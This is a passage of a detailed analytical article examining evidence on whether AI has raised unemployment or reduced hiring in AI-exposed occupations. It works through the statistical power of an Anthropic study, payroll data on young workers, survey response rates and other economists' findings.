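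Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Frank and colleagues note that job postings for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. A tax change may have contributed to the decline. From 2022, US companies had to deduct domestic research spending, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of immediately. Frank and his coauthors present this explanation as a hypothesis because they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of the tax change's effect on employment.

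Both changes would raise unemployment among programmers, who have the highest observed exposure. In the claims data, average unemployment risk in computer and mathematical occupations was 87% higher in 2023–25 than in 2022. Part of that increase was a return to normal from an unusually low level, but risk also rose to about a fifth above its 2015–19 average. In office and administrative support, another highly exposed field, risk rose by only 22% and stayed slightly below its 2015–19 average. A general AI effect should have appeared in both fields, so the difference suggests a cause specific to technology, although AI's rapid progress in coding could be part of it.

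Research on young workers offers some evidence against these alternatives, though it measures employment, not unemployment. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that the gap between more and less exposed young workers remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or control for exposure to interest rates. The gap also kept widening through mid-2026, well after rates had peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. In their February analysis, they found that the decline for exposed young workers became significant only in 2024, after allowing for changes in each firm's overall employment. They attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other causes.

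### Shocks to manual work

Anything that raises unemployment among cooks, mechanics or laborers will make exposed workers look better by comparison. Tariffs could do this because they disrupt manufacturing and transporting goods, which is mostly manual work. The claims data from Frank and colleagues show that average unemployment risk rose by 27% in production jobs and 28% in transportation between 2022 and 2023–25, compared with 5% in construction and 9% in food preparation and serving. These averages don't show how much of the increase, if any, came from tariffs. But because unemployment risk rose so unevenly across low-exposure jobs, the result depends partly on which of them are in the comparison group.

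The seasons could have a similar effect. Unemployment in construction and grounds maintenance varies with the weather much more than it does in office work. A baseline of August to October leaves out the winter, while the months after ChatGPT's release include several winters. Unless Massenkoff and McCrory adjusted for this, the unexposed group's average rate would be higher after the release than before it even if the economy hadn't changed, which would lower the estimated effect of AI. Comparing each month with the same month in earlier years would avoid the problem. Frank and his coauthors adjust for the seasons in this way, and the narrowing they found from 2022 remains.

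### Sorting past workers by 2025 usage

Massenkoff and McCrory use Claude data from August and November 2025 to classify workers back to 2016. Keeping the classification fixed helps because the groups don't change every time people find a new use for Claude. But it also counts people as exposed from the day of ChatGPT's release, even if AI reached their work much later, which makes any average effect look smaller.

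A more serious problem is that changes in the job market may affect the usage data. Chen and colleagues warn that actual adoption is likely to be correlated with changes in wages and employment at the time. For example, growing companies might be quicker to buy AI tools, which would make the occupations they hire for look both exposed and healthy. Conversely, if an occupation had already lost many workers to AI, fewer people would be left to use Claude for its tasks. Some of those tasks might then fall short of 100 uses, which would lower the occupation's score and perhaps move it out of the exposed group. API traffic would offset this if companies had automated the work with Claude, but not if they had used a competitor's model.

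Eckhardt and Goldschlag also ran their comparison with the 2023 β ratings, which avoid this circularity because they were made before most of the outcomes and do not depend on who later adopted AI. Between 2022–23 and 2024–25, unemployment among the most exposed fifth rose by about 0.2 percentage points relative to everyone else.

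## How large a rise the comparison could miss

Massenkoff and McCrory's estimate is small enough for chance to explain, so exposure to AI may have had no effect on unemployment, or an effect too small to distinguish from noise in the data. In their closing discussion, they write that they "find no impact" on unemployment in the most exposed occupations. Earlier in the paper, they say they could detect a relative rise on the order of one percentage point, so it would be more exact to say they found no impact of about that size or larger.

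### Confidence intervals and power

A survey's estimate varies slightly depending on which households happen to be in the sample, and the standard error measures how much it typically varies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) gives the usual rule for a 95% confidence interval, which runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above. If the Census Bureau repeated a survey many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. An estimate is statistically significant at this level if its interval excludes zero.

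In one of the document's examples, the estimated number of unemployed men rises by 150,000 in a month, with a standard error of 126,000. The 90% interval, which uses 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96, runs from −57,000 to 357,000. Because the interval includes zero, the Bureau says one "cannot assert" at this level of confidence that unemployment changed. But a true rise of 300,000 would fit the data just as well as no change, since both are 150,000 from the estimate.

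Massenkoff and McCrory derive their one-point limit from the confidence interval of the pooled estimate, and call it "merely a ballpark estimate". The main text doesn't say how reliably they would detect a rise of that size. The calculation below assumes that one point is half the width of a 95% interval:

standard error = 1 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 0.5 points

Statistical power is the chance that a study will produce a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Suppose exposure had truly raised unemployment by one point. Chance would push the estimate above one point about half the time and below it the other half, and only the estimates above one point would be significant. The study would therefore have 50% power, no better than a coin toss. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which requires a larger true effect:

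(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.51 ≈ 1.4 points

The extra 0.84 standard errors put the true effect far enough above the cutoff that four out of five estimates clear it.

Other readings of "detectable" give somewhat different numbers. If Massenkoff and McCrory used a 90% interval, the standard error would be 0.6 points, and the rise would have to be about 1.5 points for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If they meant that the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a one-point rise, the standard error would be about 0.36 points, and any estimate above 0.7 points would be statistically significant.

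Low power also makes a statistically significant result harder to interpret. If the true rise and the standard error were both half a percentage point, about one study in six would find a significant increase, and those studies would all overstate the rise by a factor of about two or more.

### What one percentage point means in people

One point is a large change for workers whose unemployment rate is normally about 3%, because it means a third more of them are unemployed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the US labor force at 170.5 million in November 2026. A quarter of that is 42.6 million people, so a 3% rate corresponds to about 1.28 million unemployed and each additional point to another 426,000. (These figures are slightly too high, because the labor force includes people who have never worked and so have no occupation.)

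The table applies the assumed standard error to rises of different sizes. It supposes that unemployment in the unexposed group stays the same.

| True rise in the exposed group | New unemployment rate | Additional unemployed people | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 3.5% | 213,000 | 16% |
| 1 point | 4% | 426,000 | 50% |
| 1.4 points | 4.4% | 597,000 | about 80% |
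| 2 points | 5% | 853,000 | 98% |
| 3 points | 6% | 1,279,000 | over 99% |

These figures are for the additional people unemployed at any one time, but the number who lose a job over a year could be higher. If each displaced worker searched for six months, about 71,000 extra job losses a month, or roughly 850,000 a year, would keep another 426,000 people unemployed. The study would have only an even chance of detecting a rise of that size.

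The rise would not show up in the national unemployment rate either. An extra 426,000 unemployed people would raise that rate by a quarter of a percentage point. The Brookings Institution commentary *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* puts the margin of error on a single month's national rate at about 0.3 points either way.

### The two layoff scenarios

Massenkoff and McCrory describe two scenarios to illustrate what their method could detect, both with rises in unemployment well above the detection limit. In the more extreme one, every worker in the most exposed tenth of the workforce is laid off. They calculate that unemployment would rise from 3% to 43% in the exposed group and from 4% to 13% nationally.

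The most exposed tenth of all workers makes up two fifths of the top quarter, which is why the group's rate rises by about 40 points. If the other three fifths keep their 3% unemployment rate, and the remaining nine tenths of the national workforce keep a 4% rate, the results are close to theirs:

exposed group: 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 3% = 41.8%

whole country: 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 4% = 13.6%

The small differences could come from rounding, or from whole occupations not dividing evenly into tenths and quarters. With the November 2026 labor force, more than 16 million people would lose their jobs, a rise large enough to notice without difference-in-differences.

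The milder scenario is a "Great Recession for white-collar workers". US unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in the 2007–2009 recession, and a similar doubling would raise the exposed group's rate from 3% to 6%. Under the assumption above, that three-point rise is nearly six standard errors, so Massenkoff and McCrory are right that it should be visible. If the rise had only just begun, it would be clearer in the monthly chart than in the pooled average.

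The study is therefore good evidence that AI had not caused a white-collar recession by the time the data ended. It is much weaker evidence against a rise in unemployment a third as large, which would still leave hundreds of thousands more people looking for work.

### A sharp rise in one occupation

The exposed group is so large that a crisis in a single occupation might hardly affect its unemployment rate. The effect on the group depends on how much of it the occupation makes up:

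rise in the group's rate = occupation's share of the group × rise in the occupation's rate

An occupation with 400,000 workers would make up just under 1% of the exposed group. If its unemployment rate rose from 3% to 13%, another 40,000 people would be out of work, but the group's rate would rise by only 0.09 points. Even if everyone in the occupation lost their job, the group's rate would rise by slightly less than one point. A ten-point rise would add a full point to the group's rate only if it hit occupations employing about 4.3 million people.

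Narrowing the exposed group reduces this problem. The top 5% of workers contains about 8.5 million people, so the same 40,000 job losses would raise that group's unemployment rate by almost half a percentage point, five times as much as in the top quarter. The sample would be five times smaller, but because sampling error varies with the inverse square root of sample size, it would only be a little over twice as large. Massenkoff and McCrory's check with the 95th percentile cutoff, which found no increase, is therefore useful evidence against a large effect concentrated in the most exposed occupations. It provides little evidence about occupations further down the top quarter, and a rise of half a point might be too small to detect even in the narrower group.

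### Workers in the wrong group

Mistakes in sorting workers make a real effect look smaller. Suppose that AI raises unemployment by one point among people whose jobs are truly exposed and has no effect on anyone else. If a fifth of the exposed group doesn't belong there, the group's rate rises by only 0.8 points. If a tenth of the supposedly unexposed group is in fact exposed, that group's rate rises by 0.1 points, which the method then subtracts:

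measured effect = true effect × (truly exposed share of the exposed group − truly exposed share of the unexposed group)

1 point × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.7 points

With this many errors, a true effect would have to be two points rather than 1.4 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The shares are invented, but the weaknesses of the exposure scores make errors of this kind likely. The CPS may also record the wrong occupation for some people, because one member of a household can answer for the others and, the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns, may not know enough to answer correctly.

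The formula assumes that sorting errors are unrelated to who loses a job. They could be related, for example if occupations that have already shrunk generate less Claude use, and the bias could then go in either direction.

### A rise shared by both groups

If AI raised unemployment by one point in every occupation, about 1.7 million more people would be unemployed and the estimated effect would be zero. Massenkoff and McCrory don't attribute a rise to AI if it is the same in more and less exposed occupations. This rule is sensible, since a general slowdown is a more obvious explanation when cooks and programmers lose their jobs at the same rate. But it relies on an assumption about how AI affects the economy that the comparison can't test.

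A partly shared rise is more plausible than an exactly equal one. Office workers who lose their jobs eat out less, for example, and restaurants may then need fewer cooks. If AI raised unemployment by 1.5 points in the exposed group and 0.7 points in the unexposed group, about a million more people would be unemployed across the two groups, not counting the 45% of workers in neither. The method would attribute only the 0.8-point difference to exposure. With a standard error of 0.5 points, the chance of a statistically significant result would be about one in three.

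The national unemployment rate fell by half a point in the year to November 2026, so any large economy-wide increase from AI over that year would have to have been offset by improvements elsewhere or by people leaving the labor force.

### A smaller survey sample

Fewer people now answer the survey that all of these estimates depend on. The CPS sample is no larger than it was in 1981, although the population it represents has grown by 61%, according to the Bureau's *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026). Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago. At that ratio, the exposed group contains roughly 12,000 respondents each month, of whom about 365 are unemployed. A one-percentage-point rise in the group's unemployment rate would add about 120.

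*Federal Statistics* (2026), a report from Congress's audit agency, GAO, shows that the survey's response rate fell from 87% in 2015 to 69% in 2025. In November 2025 the rate was 64%, which Brookings describes as the lowest in recent history. The survey has no data for October 2025 because of the federal government shutdown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used to require enough precision for a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points in the national unemployment rate to be statistically significant. In April 2025 it relaxed the requirement to 0.3 points.

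The fall in the response rate from 87% to 69% makes the Anthropic study's estimates only modestly less precise. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so they become about 12% larger. A more serious problem would arise if the people who stopped responding had different unemployment rates from those who still answer. Studies reviewed by GAO found little bias of this kind in the national rate, but they did not examine the years after 2021. Brookings cites research showing that nonresponse has been related to income since 2020, which could affect a comparison between two groups with very different earnings. Difference-in-differences would remove a constant bias but not one that grew after ChatGPT's release.

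Sampling error alone may not explain why Massenkoff and McCrory's detection limit is as high as one point. Treating the exposed group's 12,000 respondents as a simple random sample gives a standard error of about 0.15 points for one month's unemployment rate. That is close to a real example in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals*, where a 2.8% rate among college graduates has a standard error of 0.13. If the unexposed group's rate is about 5.5%, its standard error would be about 0.19. The Bureau's formula for comparing two separate groups then gives the standard error of the gap:

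√(0.15² + 0.19²) ≈ 0.24 points

Comparing the gap in two single months, far enough apart for the samples to be independent, would raise the standard error to about 0.34 points, giving a 95% interval of about 0.7 points either way. Averaging over several years should narrow that interval. Massenkoff and McCrory may have allowed for shocks that hit a whole occupation at once, such as layoffs across the software industry, or they may have rounded up to be cautious. If they rounded up, the study could detect increases somewhat smaller than one point.

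The researchers expect the limit to change as new data arrive, but each extra month will help less than a month of entirely new households would. The Census Bureau interviews each household eight times over 16 months, so many of the same people appear in neighboring months.

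## Why slower hiring of young workers may not show up as unemployment

Even a much larger survey would miss some of the harm AI might do, because someone can fail to get a job without raising any occupation's unemployment rate. Suppose an occupation has 970,000 workers and 30,000 unemployed people who last worked in it, for a rate of 3.0%. If employers lay off 10,000 workers who then look for new jobs, the rate rises to 4.0%. If 10,000 workers instead retire and employers don't hire graduates to replace them, the occupation shrinks just as much, but its unemployment rate rises only to 3.03%, because graduates who never worked in the occupation aren't counted among its unemployed.

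### Unemployment as a balance of flows

The unemployment rate depends on how fast people lose jobs and how fast unemployed people find them. Let s be the separation rate and f the job-finding rate, which here means the share of unemployed people who start a job in a given month. The number of unemployed people stays constant when as many people enter unemployment as leave it:

s × number employed = f × number unemployed

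Dividing both sides by the labor force and solving for the unemployment rate, u, gives:

u = s ÷ (s + f)

If 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and 30% of unemployed people find one, the unemployment rate settles at 1 ÷ (1 + 30), or 3.2%. If employers hire more slowly and 25% of unemployed people find a job each month, the rate settles at 1 ÷ (1 + 25), or 3.8%.

In the first case, with a labor force of 100,000, about 970 people lose a job each month and 970 find one. When f, the share of unemployed people who find a job each month, falls to a quarter, only about 810 people find a job in the first month while 970 still lose one. Unemployment rises until the number of people finding jobs again equals the number losing them. More than four fifths of the rise happens within six months.

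Slower hiring can therefore raise unemployment without more layoffs. But in this example, a one-sixth slowdown in job finding raises unemployment by only 0.6 percentage points, less than the one-point increase that Massenkoff and McCrory say they could detect.

The rise disappears if people also lose or leave jobs less often. If s also falls by a sixth, to 0.83%, the unemployment rate stays at 3.2%. Something like this has happened in the United States, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues find in payroll data that both hiring and separation rates have fallen since 2022 across age groups and levels of AI exposure. Economists call this a "low hire, low fire" labor market. The separation rates include people who quit for another job, so the payroll rates can't be used directly in the formula, but they moved in the directions that would keep unemployment low.

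The formula also assumes that everyone is either working or looking for work. But many young people go straight from school into a job without being unemployed in between. If employers hire fewer of them, f may not change.

### Where people go when employers don't hire them

The effect of slower hiring on the Anthropic comparison depends on what people do instead of the exposed job they would have had. The table leaves out the very small effect of having fewer workers in the denominator of the unemployment rate.

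| What the person does instead | How the CPS counts them | Exposed group's unemployment rate | Unexposed group's unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for a first job | Unemployed, with no occupation | No change | No change |
| Looks for work after a student job in a restaurant kitchen | Unemployed cook | No change | Rises |
| Studies or stops looking | Out of the labor force | No change | No change |
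| Takes a job as a bartender | Employed bartender | No change | Falls very slightly |
| Looks for work after losing an earlier exposed job | Unemployed in an exposed occupation | Rises | No change |

Only the person in the last row raises the exposed group's unemployment rate. Massenkoff and McCrory recognize much of this problem, writing that many young workers are entering the labor market without a listed occupation, and that those who can't find work may leave the labor force instead of becoming unemployed.

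Student jobs are a bigger problem because they push the estimate in the wrong direction. The unexposed group makes up about 51 million people in the November 2026 labor force. If 100,000 graduates couldn't find office work and had last worked in kitchens or bars, they would raise that group's unemployment rate by about 0.2 points. The difference-in-differences estimate would fall by the same amount, which would make it look as if AI had protected exposed workers.

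Returning to school can also hide a weak job market for a while. A graduate who can't find a job and enrolls in a master's program is not counted as unemployed unless she is also looking for work. She may be counted again two years later, when she resumes her search, but if she has never held a job, she will still have no recorded occupation. Studies that group people by age or education instead of occupation can include her.

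### Fewer young people starting exposed jobs

Massenkoff and McCrory also looked at hiring directly, because the unemployment rate can miss a slowdown in hiring young workers. The Current Population Survey includes many of the same people in consecutive months, so the researchers could count how many 22- to 25-year-olds reported a job they had not had the month before. They counted job starts in exposed and unexposed occupations separately.

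About 2% of young workers started an unexposed job each month, and that share held steady. The share starting an exposed job began to diverge from it in 2024, falling by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which young workers started exposed jobs was 14% below its 2022 level. Workers over 25 showed no such decrease.

The half-point and 14% figures are two measures of the same decline. The monthly rate fell by roughly half a point once the two series had separated. The 14% is a proportional fall, averaged over a period that includes 2023, when little had changed. Suppose the rate for exposed jobs was also 2% in 2022. A half-point fall would then be a 25% drop. If the rate stayed at 2% throughout 2023 and was 1.5% in 2024 and 2025, the three-year average would be 17% below the 2022 level, close to the published 14%.

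This measure is the "job finding rate" in Anthropic's web version and the "job start rate" in the PDF. The PDF's name is better because the 2% is a share of young workers, many of whom already have a job, so it is not the f in the formula above. A young person who moves from one employer to another counts as a job start without having been unemployed.

The chart of these results originally had its labels reversed, so it appeared to show young people's entry into unexposed jobs falling while entry into exposed jobs held steady, the opposite of what the text described. Anthropic corrected the chart on March 8, TechInformed reported.

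Massenkoff and McCrory call the 14% drop "just barely statistically significant". At the usual 95% level, the confidence interval runs from almost no decline to one of about 28%. The interval is wide largely because the sample is small. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the CPS has reached between 44,000 and 51,000 employed people of all ages each month since 2021. If 4,000 of them are aged 22 to 25, a 2% rate means 80 job starts a month, and a fall of half a percentage point means 20 fewer. Massenkoff and McCrory also examined several other outcomes, and the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely it is that one will be statistically significant by chance.

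The researchers offer several other interpretations of the decline in young people starting exposed jobs. Those who did not start these jobs may have stayed in the jobs they had, taken different ones or gone back to school. The researchers also warn that surveys are more prone to error when measuring job changes. This last point casts doubt on the decline itself. Under the other interpretations, fewer young people did start exposed jobs, but the consequences may have been mild.

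The rate at which young people started unexposed jobs held steady at 2%. If those not hired into exposed jobs had taken unexposed ones instead, that rate should have risen by up to half a point, since the rates for exposed and unexposed jobs both appear to be shares of the same young population. Some may have taken jobs in the middle 45% of the workforce, which neither series covers. Or young people may have moved into unexposed jobs and kept the rate steady when it would otherwise have fallen.

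### What payroll records show

The best-known evidence of a decline in employment among young workers comes from "Canaries in the Coal Mine", a paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that uses ADP's payroll records. Its main sample contains between 250,000 and 350,000 employed people aged 22 to 25 each month, far more than the CPS. The sample includes only full-time employees at firms with records for every month since January 2021.

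The 16% relative decline in the November 2025 version comes from comparing young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at the same firm, so a company that cuts all types of jobs by the same proportion doesn't affect it. Massenkoff and McCrory cite the paper as finding a fall of 6% to 16%. The 6% is the drop in young workers' employment in exposed jobs, without comparing it to employment in other jobs.

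In August 2026 Brynjolfsson and his coauthors published a new version with data up to June 2026 and a different headline measure. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs. The earlier estimate of 16% used a different method, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much the gap grew. By the new method, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

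Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%, so the 19% is also not the share of young people who lost work. Of every 1,000 young employees in November 2022, about 570 worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. An 11% fall removed about 63 of those jobs, while 10% growth in the other occupations added about 43. Growth in less exposed jobs therefore offset most of the loss, which fits the idea that many young people took other work.

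The figures compare mostly different people, however, because almost everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had left that age group by June 2026. The later cohort found fewer openings in exposed occupations. Data on hiring and separations are consistent with this reading. Young workers' separation rates fell in both the most and the least exposed occupations, by at least as much in the most exposed, while a gap in hiring rates opened after 2022. If employers had been pushing young people out, separations in exposed jobs should have risen relative to those in less exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors do cite one study, by Hyman and colleagues, with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed college-educated workers in California.

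### How much of the payroll gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and his coauthors present their results as descriptive facts, not as estimates of AI's effect. One alternative explanation is the rise in interest rates. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changes the figure to 17.8 points. This adjustment is not conclusive, because the sensitivity measure comes from changes in monetary policy before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

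Employers also hired heavily for exposed jobs during the pandemic, and some of the later decline was a correction. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment in the most exposed fifth rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth. Relative employment then fell by about 30 points, which reversed the pandemic rise and took exposed workers 17 points below their 2018–19 level. Nearly all of that further drop came after November 2022. A simple return to normal should have stopped at the 2018–19 level, although employers who had hired too many people might also have overcorrected.

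A general hiring slowdown could hurt young workers in exposed jobs most even if AI played no part. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers enter the labor market at 22 or later and depend on new hiring. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors acknowledge this but find a similar gap between exposed and other jobs when they look only at jobs that don't require a degree, and when they look at 18- to 21-year-olds.

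Controlling for education weakens the result more than controlling for interest rates does. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the relative decline from 18 points to 9. In a second sample, with firms observed since 2021, it falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer significant. If pandemic disruption to schooling or some other problem hurt graduates in general, the smaller figures are closer to AI's effect. But language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect, and the data don't show which explanation is right.

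The within-firm estimate, the main result in 2025, has also become less reliable. For the new version, the researchers improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupation codes. Under the sample rules from their August 2025 release, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth is now about 5% and not significant, compared with about 11% in that release. The next fifth shows a significant decline of about 12%. Under looser rules, both declines are significant, at about 7% and 11%. If exposure is the cause, it is odd that the second most exposed group shows the larger fall, though the difference may be noise.

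The American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, also shows a smaller gap than ADP's payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 2.2 points relative to the least exposed fifth, with an interval that included zero. The comparable fall in the ADP data was 13.2 points. The two sources nearly agree on professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. But in education, health care and public administration, the survey shows exposed young workers gaining 25 points, while ADP shows them losing 7. Recent revisions to the survey's population weights account for part of the discrepancy. The payroll result is therefore more convincing for office industries than for the whole economy.

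The evidence most specific to AI comes from how people use Claude. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations where a larger share of that use is automated. For each standard deviation increase in the automated share, growth was about 10 percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds, 4 points lower among 26- to 30-year-olds and less than 1 point lower among workers over 40. Growth was not slower where more of the use was augmentative. Interest rates and pandemic hiring would not obviously produce this pattern. But another characteristic of easily automated jobs could still be responsible, because occupations were not randomly assigned to different kinds of AI use.

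### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report, makes a similar argument about white-collar workers of all ages. The Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labor market, published it with RAISE US. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, describes RAISE US as a bipartisan nonprofit with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI. Anthropic is one of RAISE US's anchor partners.

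The report estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*, Axios). The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" rather than laid off.

Part of the shortfall is an actual decline of about 700,000 white-collar jobs since April 2023, a period in which the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. But the total of 1.5 million depends on how well the old trend predicts what would have happened without AI. If the labor force is growing more slowly than before the pandemic, for example, fewer people are available to fill new jobs, and the projection is too high.

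The report's researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the gap. The end of the boom is a good explanation for a fall from an unusually high peak, but a less convincing one for employment ending up 4.5% below the long-run path, unless employers cut back too far. High interest rates could hold employment below the path for longer. The trend comparison can't separate either cause from AI, because the shortfall includes the effects of anything that has slowed white-collar job growth.

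If 1.5 million more people were unemployed, the national rate would be about 0.9 percentage points higher. Yet the rate was 4.0% in November 2026, lower than a year earlier. The estimate can still be right if most of the people who would have filled these jobs are working elsewhere or have left the labor force, but it can't be read as a count of people looking for work.

The report also finds that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was between 3% and 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed. This comparison is more useful than the trend line for studying young workers, because a slowdown that affected entry-level hiring equally in every industry would not produce this difference. But the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when employers in those industries may have been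 unusually willing to hire beginners.

ADP's figures for workers of all ages are stronger. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Some of the difference from the Burning Glass figures must come from how each source defines the jobs it counts. The ADP sample also leaves out firms that closed, and its employment has grown faster than the national total, so it may understate how much white-collar hiring has weakened.

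## Other studies of unemployment in AI-exposed jobs

The clearest challenge to Anthropic's result came in November 2026 from Barış Kaymak, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) reports that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks are more exposed to AI's capabilities, especially among young workers. It also finds that workers in exposed occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing or leaving their jobs at a faster pace.

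Massenkoff and McCrory also measured a slight relative rise in exposed workers' unemployment. The two studies differ on whether the rise is distinguishable from noise.

### Longer searches without more layoffs

Slower job finding is harder to notice than layoffs because no employer announces it. But the job seekers in Kaymak's study had already worked in an exposed occupation, so they count toward that occupation's unemployment rate, unlike graduates looking for a first job.

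Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), two economists at the Richmond Fed, had described a similar pattern three months earlier in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*. They attribute almost all of the recent rise in US unemployment to a fall in the rate at which people leave unemployment. The rate fell more for workers in occupations highly exposed to AI, which they take as a sign that AI is affecting the labor market. It also fell most for people with stable employment histories, whom they call primary workers.

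They then asked how much of the overall decline exposed workers account for. The Richmond Fed's technical appendix splits unemployed people into five groups by work history and AI exposure, and compares each month up to March 2026 with July 2023:

change in overall rate = sum of (change in group's rate × group's average share of the unemployed) + sum of (change in group's share × group's average rate)

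Suppose exposed primary workers make up 15% of the unemployed, and the share of them who leave unemployment each month falls from 35% to 25%. This lowers the overall exit rate by 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 percentage points. If the overall exit rate fell by 6 points, the group would account for only a quarter of the decline, even though its own rate fell by 10 points.

The real figures follow this pattern. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) finds the largest decline among exposed primary workers, but that group is too small to account for the national decline on its own. Less exposed workers account for roughly half of it, and Borovičková and Macaluso conclude that AI exposure is important but not dominant. Finding a job has become harder for many people whose work has little to do with AI, and a comparison like Kaymak's measures only the additional difficulty in exposed occupations.

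Two Wall Street banks also report longer job searches. In August, Morgan Stanley estimated that AI had added 0.15 percentage points to the unemployment rate, according to Allwork.Space's *AI Is Starting To Push Young Workers Out Of The Job Market* (2026). It found that unemployment had risen most among 22- to 27-year-olds and that people in exposed occupations were taking longer to find new jobs. Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) reports that in October Goldman Sachs put the delay at about five weeks and found the largest effect on workers aged 35 and over. Both banks advise investors, so their estimates deserve more caution than research with published methods.

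Goldman's emphasis on older workers is compatible with Kaymak's finding about the young, because older workers could face the longer delay in finding work while young workers' unemployment rises more. The same delay raises a group's unemployment rate more if its members become unemployed more often. If 2% of young workers lose or leave a job each month and each searches for one extra month, their unemployment rate rises by roughly two points. If 0.8% of older workers do so and each searches for an extra month and a half, their rate rises by about 1.2 points.

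Dallas Fed researchers found in January 2026 that employment of young people in exposed occupations had fallen mainly because fewer of them were moving straight from outside the labor force into a job. Layoffs and low job-finding rates among the unemployed were not the main cause.

The Dallas researchers were explaining employment and Kaymak was explaining unemployment, so both can be right. But if unemployed young people had been finding jobs much more slowly, that should have reduced their employment too. The two results are most consistent if job finding had slowed only a little in the period the Dallas data cover and slowed further during 2026.

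### Studies that found no relative rise

In their August 2025 analysis, the usual benchmark for the opposite view, Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less among the most exposed workers than among the least exposed. They also checked whether exposed workers were leaving the labor force, which would keep them out of the unemployment rate. For each exposure group, they measured the probability that a worker would be outside the labor force a year later. This probability was lowest for the most exposed group and had been roughly flat since 2022. Such exits are therefore a poor explanation for low unemployment among people who already had exposed jobs, at least up to early 2025.

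Researchers disagreed even then. A St. Louis Fed report published that month suggested that the country "may be witnessing the early stages of AI-driven job displacement", according to CFO Brew's *Industries with most AI prevalence could be showing early signs* (2025).

Erika McEntarfer, who ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics until August 2025, said at a Stanford economic summit in March 2026 that unemployment was edging up in the most exposed occupations, "but much more slowly than it is rising for everyone else." *AI's on the job* (2026), the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's account of the event, reports that she also said the hiring slowdown of the previous 18 months had mostly affected manual jobs. Such a slowdown could hide a smaller problem among exposed workers.

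In SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, McEntarfer and two Stanford colleagues later updated Eckhardt and Goldschlag's calculation, using the original code. They found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points for the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth, and concluded that the job market is softening broadly. The difference is now only 0.08 points, so "much more slowly" no longer describes the rise among the most exposed workers.

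The change from the earlier benchmark is more informative than either result alone:

| Rise in unemployment since 2022 | By early 2025 | In the 2026 update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth | 0.30 points | 0.77 points | +0.47 points |
| Least exposed fifth | 0.94 points | 0.85 points | −0.09 points |
| Difference | −0.64 points | −0.08 points | **+0.56 points** |

After early 2025, unemployment among exposed workers rose by more than half a percentage point relative to unemployment among the least exposed. Some of this may be seasonal, because the earlier figures end in winter, when outdoor work is scarce. Still, the timing is what one would expect if AI began to affect unemployment only once more employers were using it. The rise also brings the Stanford figures closer to Kaymak's finding.

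Fairlie and Wu looked for an effect among new graduates in the summer of 2026, where many people expected it to appear first. They used the CPS to follow 22- to 25-year-olds whose highest degree is a bachelor's and who are no longer enrolled in school. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike, and unemployment did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree.

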